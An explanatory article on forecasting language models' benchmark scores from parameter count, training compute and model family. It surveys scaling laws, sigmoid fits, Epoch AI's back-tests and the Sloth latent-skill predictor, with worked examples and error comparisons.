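# Predicting a language model's benchmark score from its size and family before running it

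## What is being predicted, and from what information?

Performance prediction for language models means estimating a model's score on a benchmark before running it on that benchmark. The estimate is based on information such as the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the scores of similar models. Methods range from a single curve of score against model size to regressions on dozens of design details. Some researchers now ask another language model for an estimate.

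Suppose a developer announces a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Several groups have already tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects. A company considering the larger model wants to know its MMLU score before paying to run the test. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) addresses nearly the same problem, estimating a 70-billion-parameter model's score from the results of smaller models in its family.

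Running one benchmark is affordable, but running the full set is less so. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, estimate that a modern release is tested on more than 40 benchmarks, and developers run the same tests many times during training to compare versions. This can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in predicting test answers, is meant for decision makers in enterprises, hospitals and schools who must judge a system with few resources for testing it. Benchmark builders want to know whether the abilities they measure will grow predictably with scale. Governments also have an interest in such forecasts. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) lists regulation, taxation and safety among the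 decisions that depend on them. A forecast is most useful to safety evaluators before the model exists, when the developer can still change its plans.

Performance prediction is older than today's general-purpose models. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* when researchers trained a separate system for each language task and nobody could test every combination of task, language and dataset. They gathered records of past experiments on nine tasks, including translation and grammatical parsing. They described each experiment by features such as the size of its training set and the distance between the languages, then fitted a regression to the scores. On translations of TED talks, its typical error was 6.04 points of BLEU, a standard translation score, compared with 7.29 for ten translation researchers given the same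 records. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction*, added confidence intervals to such estimates. This early work identified the system being tested only by a label, if at all. Facts about the model have become central inputs to the prediction now that one large model takes on every task.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters. Tokens are the word pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. From these two numbers follows a good approximation to training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that training takes:

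C ≈ 6ND

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token, using roughly two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its active size belongs in the formula rather than its larger total size.

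A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. Many models come as both a base model, which has had only the main training on text, and a post-trained model, which has had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Because this further training can change scores a lot, Maia Polo and colleagues treat the two forms as separate families. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) left post-trained models out of their data in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*.

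A benchmark is a published test that holds one or more tasks. A task here means a question set asked in a particular way, so MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt is a different task from MMLU with none. The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference. The Brier score compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options with the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). It adds up the squared differences for each question and averages these sums over all questions, so a lower score is better.

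The true score is less stable than it looks on a leaderboard. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5. An average prediction error of 2 points therefore means little unless the settings stay the same.

### From training loss to test scores

The best-established regularity in this field concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. In the notation of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, loss follows a power law in size and data:

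L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, arrived at this form after training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The constant e is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. The first term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the second is the penalty for limited training. The fit supplies all five constants. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would have half the size penalty, and another tenfold increase would halve it again, so each increase would reduce the loss by less.

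The law has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to interpret "number of parameters" in the original experiments, giving counts that differ by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each interpretation, and none of its five constants changed significantly.

A law that predicts loss doesn't by itself predict benchmark scores. Loss is averaged over every token in a large text and changes smoothly, while an exam score depends on a few answer tokens and on whether the right one gets the highest probability. A model can give the right option much more probability without gaining a point, as long as a wrong option is still more probable. A small further drop in loss can then raise the score by many points. Scores also have a floor, 25% for random guessing among four options, and a ceiling of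 100%, which is why many predictors use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

In practice, lower loss does not always bring predictable gains in benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, or showed too much noise or no trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, measuring loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training corpora looked better.

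*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability closely when the training data stays the same, even when the architecture changes. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise identifies pretraining data as the main influence on how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. These findings help a developer who controls the data, but the company in the opening example is comparing models from different developers, whose data differ and who may not publish loss figures.

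### What a predictor may use

A predictor is a fitted formula or program that estimates a model's score from facts about the model. The simplest such fact is size. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, reports a correlation of 0.82 between total parameter count and score for nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Squaring the correlation gives 0.67, so size accounts for about two thirds of the variation in scores in that small group. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 at the same 2.8 trillion parameters because of further post-training, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three different trillion-parameter models with about half as many parameters.

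Adding the number of training tokens corrects some of these errors. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher than Gopher. A predictor using size alone would have ranked Gopher higher, and one using compute alone would have predicted equal scores. Token counts do not always improve predictions this much. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on questions about characters who hold mistaken beliefs. Size, tokens and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, but only size had a statistically significant effect, about 8 points for each tenfold increase.

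The next piece of information is the model's family, which serves as a proxy for details that developers rarely publish in full, such as data quality and how the models were tuned. Maia Polo and colleagues' predictor gives each family its own constants, and testing one member is enough to estimate them. The alternative is to record such details directly. Liu and colleagues catalogued 92 base models by architecture (such as the number of layers and how the model encodes word order) and by data mix, including the share of code. The catalogue has gaps because relatively few developers release their full training data.

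The opening example predicts a model's score from the scores of its smaller siblings. These siblings share the same training recipe, but an open family usually has only three to five sizes, according to Ruan and colleagues. A line through so few points can miss badly, so a range is more useful than a single number. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to calculate such a range, for example for a larger Qwen 2 model from siblings with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

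The predictors described so far don't require anyone to run the model. A predictor can also use the model's scores on other benchmarks, which are direct evidence about that particular model, but someone must first have run it on those benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use such scores to fill in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which public sources supply less than a quarter of the cells.

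The last kind of information is the model's name. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems. A name can reveal a system's family, version and sometimes size, and it may also let Claude use other information about the system from its training text. All seven benchmarks came out before that training text ends, so the estimates may draw partly on published results.

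### Four tests of rising difficulty

Researchers test a predictor by fitting it without some of the scores and then comparing its estimates with those scores. How hard the prediction is depends on which scores they hold out.

| Test | Available during fitting | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | The family, the size and the task, each in other records | A combination that no record contains |
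| New size | One or more models of the family, usually the smallest | Other sizes, usually larger |
| New family | Other families on the same task | Every model of one family |
| New task | Results on other tasks | Every result on one task |

The first test is mostly interpolation, or prediction within the range of the fitting data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this about their own study of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* If the records include a model's results with one and with three worked examples in the prompt, its result with two is not hard to guess.

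Predicting the score of a new model size usually requires extrapolation, because the model people ask about tends to be the largest. In an early example of this difficulty, Xia and colleagues varied the amount of training data for two language pairs and used a regression to predict the translation scores. The typical error was 1.83 BLEU points for Turkish to English but 9.97 for Portuguese to English. The second error was larger because the data used to fit the regression had hardly any examples of such high scores from so little text.

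When a model comes from a new family, the predictor has no scores from related models to show how effectively the developer's training methods use compute. It also has no record of how hard the questions are for any model if the task is new. The Stanford AIMS Lab competition tests prediction on new tasks. The organisers keep whole benchmarks private, and an entry must make its first predictions from descriptions of the systems and the text of the questions.

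### Measuring the error

If a predictor misses the scores of four models by 1, 3, 3 and 9 points, its median absolute error is 3 points and its mean absolute error is 4. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 5. Squaring gives the 9-point miss more weight, so the RMSE is the most useful of the three for a reader concerned about large errors.

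None of these figures shows whether the task was easy to predict. R² does, by comparing the errors with the spread of the true scores:

R² = 1 − (RMSE ÷ standard deviation of the true scores)²

R² depends on how much the true scores vary, so values from different groups of models are hard to compare. An RMSE of 5 points gives an R² of 0.94 when the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.31 when the standard deviation is 6. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean, and R² can fall below 0 on held-out models.

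Every predictor has to beat a baseline that uses no facts about the model, which is the median score of the models already tested on that task. Liu and colleagues report that this baseline has a mean absolute error of 12.25 points on MMLU with five worked examples, and that a regression on size and tokens reduces the error to 3.97. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the baseline error is only 3.72 points and the regression reduces it to 2.75. The regression therefore removes about two thirds of the baseline error on MMLU but only about a quarter on TruthfulQA, even though its remaining error is smaller on TruthfulQA.

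The baseline has to come from the same task. On one of Xia and colleagues' parsing tasks, guessing each system's overall average gave an RMSE of 17.69 points, while guessing the average of the other systems on the same dataset gave 4.96. Their regression's RMSE was 3.54, which is 80% lower than the first baseline and 29% lower than the second.

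## How well does size alone predict a score?

The simplest predictor that might beat such a baseline is one curve for all models, whatever their family. It has a single input, either parameter count or training compute. With compute, and in the form that Maia Polo and colleagues give for earlier work of this kind, the curve is

score = γ + (1 − γ) · sigmoid(α + β · log₁₀ C)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. It equals one half at x = 0 and flattens out on both sides. The constant γ is the score expected from guessing, which is 0.25 with four options and roughly 0 when the model has to write its own answer. Multiplying the sigmoid by 1 − γ scales it to the range between guessing and a perfect score. β controls how fast the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. α moves the whole curve left or right, which sets how much compute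 a model needs to get halfway from guessing to a perfect score. The test's format usually determines γ, so only α and β need fitting, and a few dozen models can be enough.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text takes ten times as many. Suppose the test has four options per question, β is 1, and the smaller model is at the midpoint of the curve. For the smaller model, the sum inside the sigmoid is then 0 and the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. For the larger model, the sum is 1, the sigmoid gives 0.731, and the score is 79.8%.

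A straight line through these two scores rises by 17.3 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It agrees with the sigmoid in the middle and goes wrong at both ends:

| Compute relative to the 7B model | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 28.6% | 10.5% |
| 1/10 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 100 | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 114.5% |

The floor also makes forecasting harder in practice. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A line fitted to the smaller models alone would forecast almost no progress. A sigmoid fitted to them does little better, because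 scores near 25% are compatible with almost any curve that starts rising at higher compute.

### Parameter count or compute

The same formula can use log₁₀ N in place of log₁₀ C. The two versions would give identical predictions if every model were trained on the same amount of text, because compute would then be a fixed multiple of size. But the amount of text varies widely. According to records from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM (2022) had about 2 training tokens per parameter, Chinchilla had 20, Llama 3 70B had 214, and Qwen2.5-32B had more than 550. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in such models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025.

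Two generations of Meta's Llama models show what this does to a forecast. Ruan and colleagues list MMLU scores of 43.8% for Llama 2 7B and 69.8% for Llama 2 70B, both with 2 trillion training tokens. A sigmoid through these two points, with γ at 0.25, has a β of about 1.5. Meta then trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the two versions of the curve disagree about the result:

| Model | Forecast from parameters | Forecast from compute | Actual MMLU score |
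|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.1% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.8% | 88.4% | 79.2% |

For the 8B model, the prediction from parameter count is off by 21 points and the prediction from compute by less than 2. For the 70B model, both are off by about 9 points, in opposite directions. These exact figures don't mean much, because a curve through two points is unreliable. The compute prediction is too high for the 70B model, plausibly because its formula treats ten times more text as equal to ten times more parameters, and the two may not raise the score equally. Maia Polo and colleagues gave size and tokens separate weights and found that the skill behind mathematics, logic and MMLU depended mainly on size and only slightly on tokens, while common-sense knowledge depended strongly on both.

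### Epoch AI's back-tests

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2023) is the main historical test of this approach. It covers MMLU and BIG-bench results for 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

Owen replaced raw compute with scaled compute, a measure that corrects for an unbalanced choice of model size and amount of training text. Owen first estimated each model's loss by putting its parameter and token counts into a scaling law. The model's scaled compute is the smallest amount of compute that could reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens.

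Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use the same measure and set out the calculation. Take the loss law from the previous section, L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e, and write l for L − e, the part of the loss that more training could remove. The α and β here are the exponents of the loss law and have nothing to do with those of the sigmoid. The cheapest model with that loss has

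N = [a(α + β) / (βl)]^(1/α) and D = [b(α + β) / (αl)]^(1/β)

and scaled compute is 6ND for these two values. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Llama 3 8B has a scaled compute of about 3.6 × 10²³, half its actual 7.2 × 10²³. A model with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens could have reached the same estimated loss for half the compute. The correction doesn't always help. Refitting the Llama 2 curve on scaled compute lowers the forecast for Llama 3 8B from 68% to 61%, which is further from the truth.

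In the back-tests, Owen fitted a curve to the models with less scaled compute and used it to predict the scores of the stronger models. On overall benchmark scores, a sigmoid extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute had a mean absolute error of 6 points. A 7B and a 70B model trained on the same text are also one order of magnitude apart, so 6 points is a reasonable first guess at the error in the company's prediction of the larger model's MMLU score.

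The error grew gradually as Owen extrapolated further. The method also needed scores from models that had already made some progress, since weak models alone gave little warning of a steep rise. Owen's forecast for BIG-bench was also uncertain. It placed human-level performance, a score of 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much.

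Individual tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks. The curves still beat both chance and guessing each task's average score, and more than half of the tasks had errors below 10%. But a minority had much larger errors, especially tasks scored by multiple choice. Scores on some tasks rose abruptly or didn't follow a sigmoid. These irregularities partly cancel out in an overall score. Epoch AI also suggests that earlier studies found performance unpredictable because they looked at too few models to show the shape of a curve.

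*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how far ahead such a curve can predict, on tasks where the model must write out a solution. The researchers predicted the success rate of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, raising the compute limit for the models in the fit step by step. Forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When every model in the fit was below that range, the error increased and the fitted constants became unreliable. The result applies to one group of models on one benchmark, so it is at best a rule of thumb for others.

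### Newer models from many families

Owen's models all came out by mid-2023. Pimpale and colleagues ran a later test on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of results. They sorted the models by release date, fitted a sigmoid to the older ones and used it to predict the scores of the next group. They did this three times. Across six benchmarks, predictions from scaled compute had an RMSE of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date alone and 6.8 for a summary of each model's other scores. When they forecast only the best models for a given amount of compute or at a given date, compute was barely more accurate than release date (11.9 points against 12.5).

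These errors are RMSEs, so they aren't directly comparable with Owen's mean absolute error of 6 points. The test was also harder in a way that matters when choosing a new model, because it held out the most recent releases, which may not resemble older ones. Denain likewise found that recent models outperform older ones with the same training compute.

Size predicted scores less well in a much larger data set. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. After allowing for developer and release period, they estimated a β of 0.79, not far from the 1 in the worked example, but compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores.

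This is partly because about 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from 211 base models, and a fine-tuned version usually has the same compute figure as its base model. A curve that predicts scores from compute therefore gives such versions the same score. Among 122 models from ten major developers, the share that compute explained rose to 45%.

Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency among major developers' models, even after allowing for compute, developer and period. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. With β at 0.79, that much extra compute is enough to raise a score from 35% to 65%, on a scale where guessing counts as zero.

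The slope also changed with scale. For the major developers' models, β was 1.10 in the half with less compute and 0.47 in the half with more. A curve fitted to small models would therefore tend to overpredict the scores of large ones, and the prediction for Llama 3 70B above was indeed too high.

Two models trained with similar compute can have scores that are even further apart. Microsoft's Phi-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia 12B each took about 2.2 × 10²² operations to train. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Phi-2 scores 57.9% on MMLU and Pythia 12B scores 25.6%, which is no better than guessing. Any curve that predicts scores from compute alone would give the two models almost the same score, so it would be wrong by at least about 16 points for one of them.

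### The best attainable score

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with this spread by estimating how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of compute used to train their base model. Their estimate is a sigmoid curve at the 98th percentile, so only 2% of models at each level of compute should score above it. For 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition mathematics problems.

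A sigmoid curve relating score to compute, meant to have 98% of models below it, was fitted to the models of one period and checked against those of the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the curve in the earliest of these checks, and its limit continued to rise. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed the target by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6. Compute therefore improves the prediction, though the flat line is already fairly close by this measure.

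The checks covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they are no evidence about extrapolation to larger models. A developer can use the curve to judge what a training budget might achieve with good post-training. For someone considering a particular model, the curve shows only roughly how high its score could be, and the model may fall well short of that. Base models' scores tracked compute even less closely, and those trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less.

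### Where parameter count works well

Recall of obscure facts is an exception to most of the above, because size alone predicts it well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers on 1,311 questions, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Parameter count alone explained 91% of the variation in scores, which rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. A model can't work out a founding year the way it can solve an algebra problem, so it has to have stored the year, and storing more facts takes more parameters.

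The questions come in seven levels of obscurity, and the scores on each level follow a sigmoid with its own midpoint. The average of several such curves is close to a straight line over a wide range of model sizes, so the straight line Li fitted is consistent with a sigmoid at each level.

Li mainly aimed to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from their scores, rather than scores from sizes. When Li left out each model in turn, the median size estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. At a slope of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, that equals an error of about 2.7 points in the score, which is very small for a predictor that uses only size.

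However, the test's design favoured this result. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models, from small to large, could answer them. About 15% of candidate questions dropped out because a smaller reference model succeeded where a larger one failed. Li also excluded models that refused too many questions or had lost ability in post-training. Model sizes ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to achieve.

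Li found that a model's release date added almost nothing to the prediction once its size was known. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Their estimate for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%.

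## What does knowing the model family add?

A curve based on compute alone predicts almost the same MMLU score for Phi-2 and Pythia 12B, although their actual scores differ by 32 points. One remedy is to fit a separate curve to each family, so that Phi models and Pythia models each have their own α and β for MMLU.

Scores within a family are hard to extrapolate from because most families have only a few sizes, and the largest is usually the one to predict. Suppose we know the MMLU scores of a family's 7B and 13B models and draw a straight line through them to predict the 70B model's score. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 7 to 70 billion parameters is 3.7 times the distance from 7 to 13 billion. If noise adds 2 points to the gap between the two known scores, the prediction is off by 7.4 points. Noise of 2 points is normal even when the test settings stay the same.

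Maia Polo and colleagues describe earlier predictors as either too restrictive or too flexible, and they designed Sloth (short for "skills scaling laws") as a compromise. In Sloth, families can differ in how efficiently they turn training into skill, but the effect of adding parameters or training text follows the same rule in every family.

### A shared slope with a family intercept

The compromise is easiest to see with compute as the only input:

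score = γ + (1 − γ) · sigmoid(α_family + β · log₁₀ C)

Here all families share the same slope, β, but each has its own intercept, α. A higher intercept means a higher score at the same compute.

In the earlier example, the test has four options, the slope is 1, and a 7B model scores 62.5%, the midpoint of the curve. If a second family has an intercept 0.8 higher, its 7B model, trained with the same compute, has 0.8 inside the sigmoid instead of 0. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.690, so the score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.690 = 76.7%. The first family would need 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much compute to match it.

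| Family intercept, relative to the first family | 7B model | 70B model, ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 lower | 48.3% | 66.2% |
| Same | 62.5% | 79.8% |
| 0.8 higher | 76.7% | 89.4% |

The advantage of 0.8 adds 14 points to the 7B models' scores but less than 10 to the 70B models' scores, because the curve flattens as scores approach the ceiling.

One tested sibling can be enough because the calculation also works backwards. If the 7B model scores 76.7%, removing the part due to guessing gives (0.767 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.69. The inverse of the sigmoid turns this into ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8. The shared curve predicted 0 for that amount of compute, so the family's intercept is 0.8 higher. Ten times more compute adds 1, which gives 1.8 for the 70B model. Applying the sigmoid and adding the guessing part back gives a predicted score of 89.4%.

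This predictor makes the strong assumption that if two families train on the same amount of text and one scores higher at 7 billion parameters, it will also score higher at 70 billion.

### How Sloth works

Sloth applies the same idea to skills instead of individual benchmarks. It assumes that a few latent skills, which nobody observes directly, drive the scores on all benchmarks. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens (N and D in the earlier formulas), the level of skill k is

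θₖ = α_family,k + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ (log s · log t)

Each family has one intercept per skill, and all families share the three β values. The intercept absorbs the effects of whatever the formula leaves out, including data quality and post-training. This makes it useful for prediction, but a high intercept doesn't show which of those factors was responsible.

If βₖ₁ equals βₖ₂ and βₖ₃ is 0, only total compute matters. The last term lets the benefit of size depend on the amount of training text. Maia Polo and colleagues added it after looking at MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench. Scores hardly rose with size among the Pythia models, which were trained on relatively little text, but rose steeply among the Qwen2 models, which were trained on much more. Families can therefore improve with size at different rates even though they share constants.

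The next step turns skills into a value for each benchmark j:

ηⱼ = λⱼ₁θ₁ + λⱼ₂θ₂ + … + bⱼ

The weights λ, called loadings, set how much each skill counts on that benchmark, and b adjusts for its difficulty. With three skills, some of the fitted loadings were:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.43 | −0.51 | 0.03 |
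| MMLU | 1.71 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (obeying instructions a program can check) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Skills are measured in standard deviations across models. If a family's reasoning intercept is half a standard deviation higher, η rises by 1.7 on GSM8K and by 0.26 on HellaSwag. A model at the midpoint of both curves would go from 50% to 85% on GSM8K and from 62.5% to 67% on HellaSwag.

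The researchers named the skills based on their own interpretation of the loadings. Many different sets of skills and loadings produce identical predictions, so they chose one that was easy to interpret. With four skills instead of three, the instruction-following skill no longer has a clear meaning.

Finally, Sloth turns η into a score:

scoreⱼ = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) · σⱼ(ηⱼ)

In the basic version, σ is the ordinary sigmoid and γ is usually the score expected from guessing. The full version learns both from the data. For each benchmark, it uses a small neural network as σ (the link function), constrained so that more skill never lowers the score. This network can fit scores that level off earlier than a sigmoid would, as they did on ARC (grade-school science questions) and HellaSwag for the Yi-1.5 family. However, the learned shape may be wrong beyond the range of models used to fit it.

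The fitting procedure adjusts all these constants together to minimise the Huber loss. This loss squares errors of up to 1 point and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a single outlier has less influence. Fitting takes seconds on a laptop, but different starting values can lead to different solutions.

Skills also reduce the number of constants to estimate. With 12 benchmarks and 30 families, a compute curve with a separate intercept for each family on each benchmark has 396 constants. Sloth with three skills has 159, not counting the learned link functions. A new family adds three intercepts instead of 12. One other model from that family with scores on all 12 benchmarks provides 12 numbers to estimate those three, so an odd result on one benchmark affects the estimates less.

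In the fitted formula, a family's intercept adds the same amount however the developer divides compute between parameters and text, so the best division for a given skill is the same for every family. With about 10²⁴ operations, the best division under the formula is 72 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 12 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. Since 72 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens were the upper limits that the researchers set from their data, these figures show the direction of the best division more than its exact values.

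### How much the intercept helps

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 30 families, or 53 when base and instruction-tuned versions count separately. The scores came from 12 benchmarks, six from each of the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They held out one family at a time, left only its smallest model in the fit, and predicted the scores of its larger models. When they held out a base family, they also held out its instruction-tuned counterpart, since the counterpart's scores could have helped predict the base family's.

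The comparison included four simpler predictors, three of which also had family intercepts. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over families and benchmarks. It omits one of the three predictors with family intercepts, which first condensed the scores into a few summary numbers and had larger errors than the other two. The last column comes from a single fit to the families with scores on both leaderboards. The ranges for Sloth cover versions with two, three and four skills.

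| Predictor | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Sloth without family intercepts | 7.0–7.1 | 4.5–4.7 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Compute with family intercepts | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Size and tokens with family intercepts | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sloth | 4.1–4.3 | 2.9–3.5 | 3.5–4.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the family intercept. Adding it to the plain compute curve removes 37% of the error on the first leaderboard and 22% on the second. Adding latent skills without it helps much less. When Llama 3 70B is predicted from the 8B model, the error in the joint fit falls from 14.4 points to 3.9 with the intercept alone, and to 3.7 with three-skill Sloth. *Skilling laws* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, December 2024), a workshop version, likewise reported an average error within 3.5 points for larger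 models such as Llama 3 70B.

On some benchmarks, Sloth is clearly better than size and tokens with family intercepts. Its error is 2.6 to 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 6.8, and 4.4 to 5.3 on MMLU, compared with 7.1. But the two methods are nearly tied on the first leaderboard as a whole. Size and tokens does better on GSM8K (5.2 against 5.9 to 7.7), and the compute curve with family intercepts has a lower error than either on HellaSwag and Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

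Some of Sloth's advantage also depends on choices the user would have to make in advance. The basic version, with a fixed sigmoid, has an error of 5.1 to 5.8 points on the first leaderboard, which is worse than the compute curve with family intercepts. With the learned link but only one skill, the error is 5.6 points. The best number of skills also varies. On MATH Level 5, two skills give an error of 2.3 points and three give 4.1.

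The value of knowing the family also varies by benchmark. Family intercepts cut Sloth's error on IFEval from about 10 points to about 5. Instruction tuning strongly improves instruction following, and you can't tell from a model's size or token count whether it has had any. On GPQA, the intercept only reduces the compute curve's error from 2.6 to 2.5 points. On TruthfulQA, it raises the error from 6.4 to 9.0, so one model's score on a benchmark can evidently be a poor guide to the scores of larger models in its family. Sloth's error on TruthfulQA is lower, at 3.8 to 4.9 points, perhaps because it estimates the intercepts from several benchmarks at once.

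This test held out families without regard to release date, so when predicting an older family such as BLOOM, the predictor could learn from models released years later. The errors therefore apply to an unfamiliar family from the same period as the others. A family released after all of them may be harder to predict.

### When the sibling is too small

The averages hide large differences between families. These are the errors on the first leaderboard when the smallest sibling is the only one in the fit:

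| Family | Smallest and largest model | One compute curve | Sloth, three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 34B | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B, 72B | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 125M, 20B | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Pythia | 70M, 12B | 2.6 | 7.6 |

For the last two families, using the sibling makes the prediction worse than ignoring the family. Their smallest models are tiny and are used to predict the scores of models more than 150 times larger.

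Very small models also tend to score near the guessing level, where a score is weak evidence about the intercept. On a four-option test with a slope of 1, an increase from 62.5% to 64.5% corresponds to 1.3 times as much compute, while an increase from 26% to 28% corresponds to more than 13 times as much. Ordinary noise in a score near 25% can therefore make a family look far more or far less efficient than it is.

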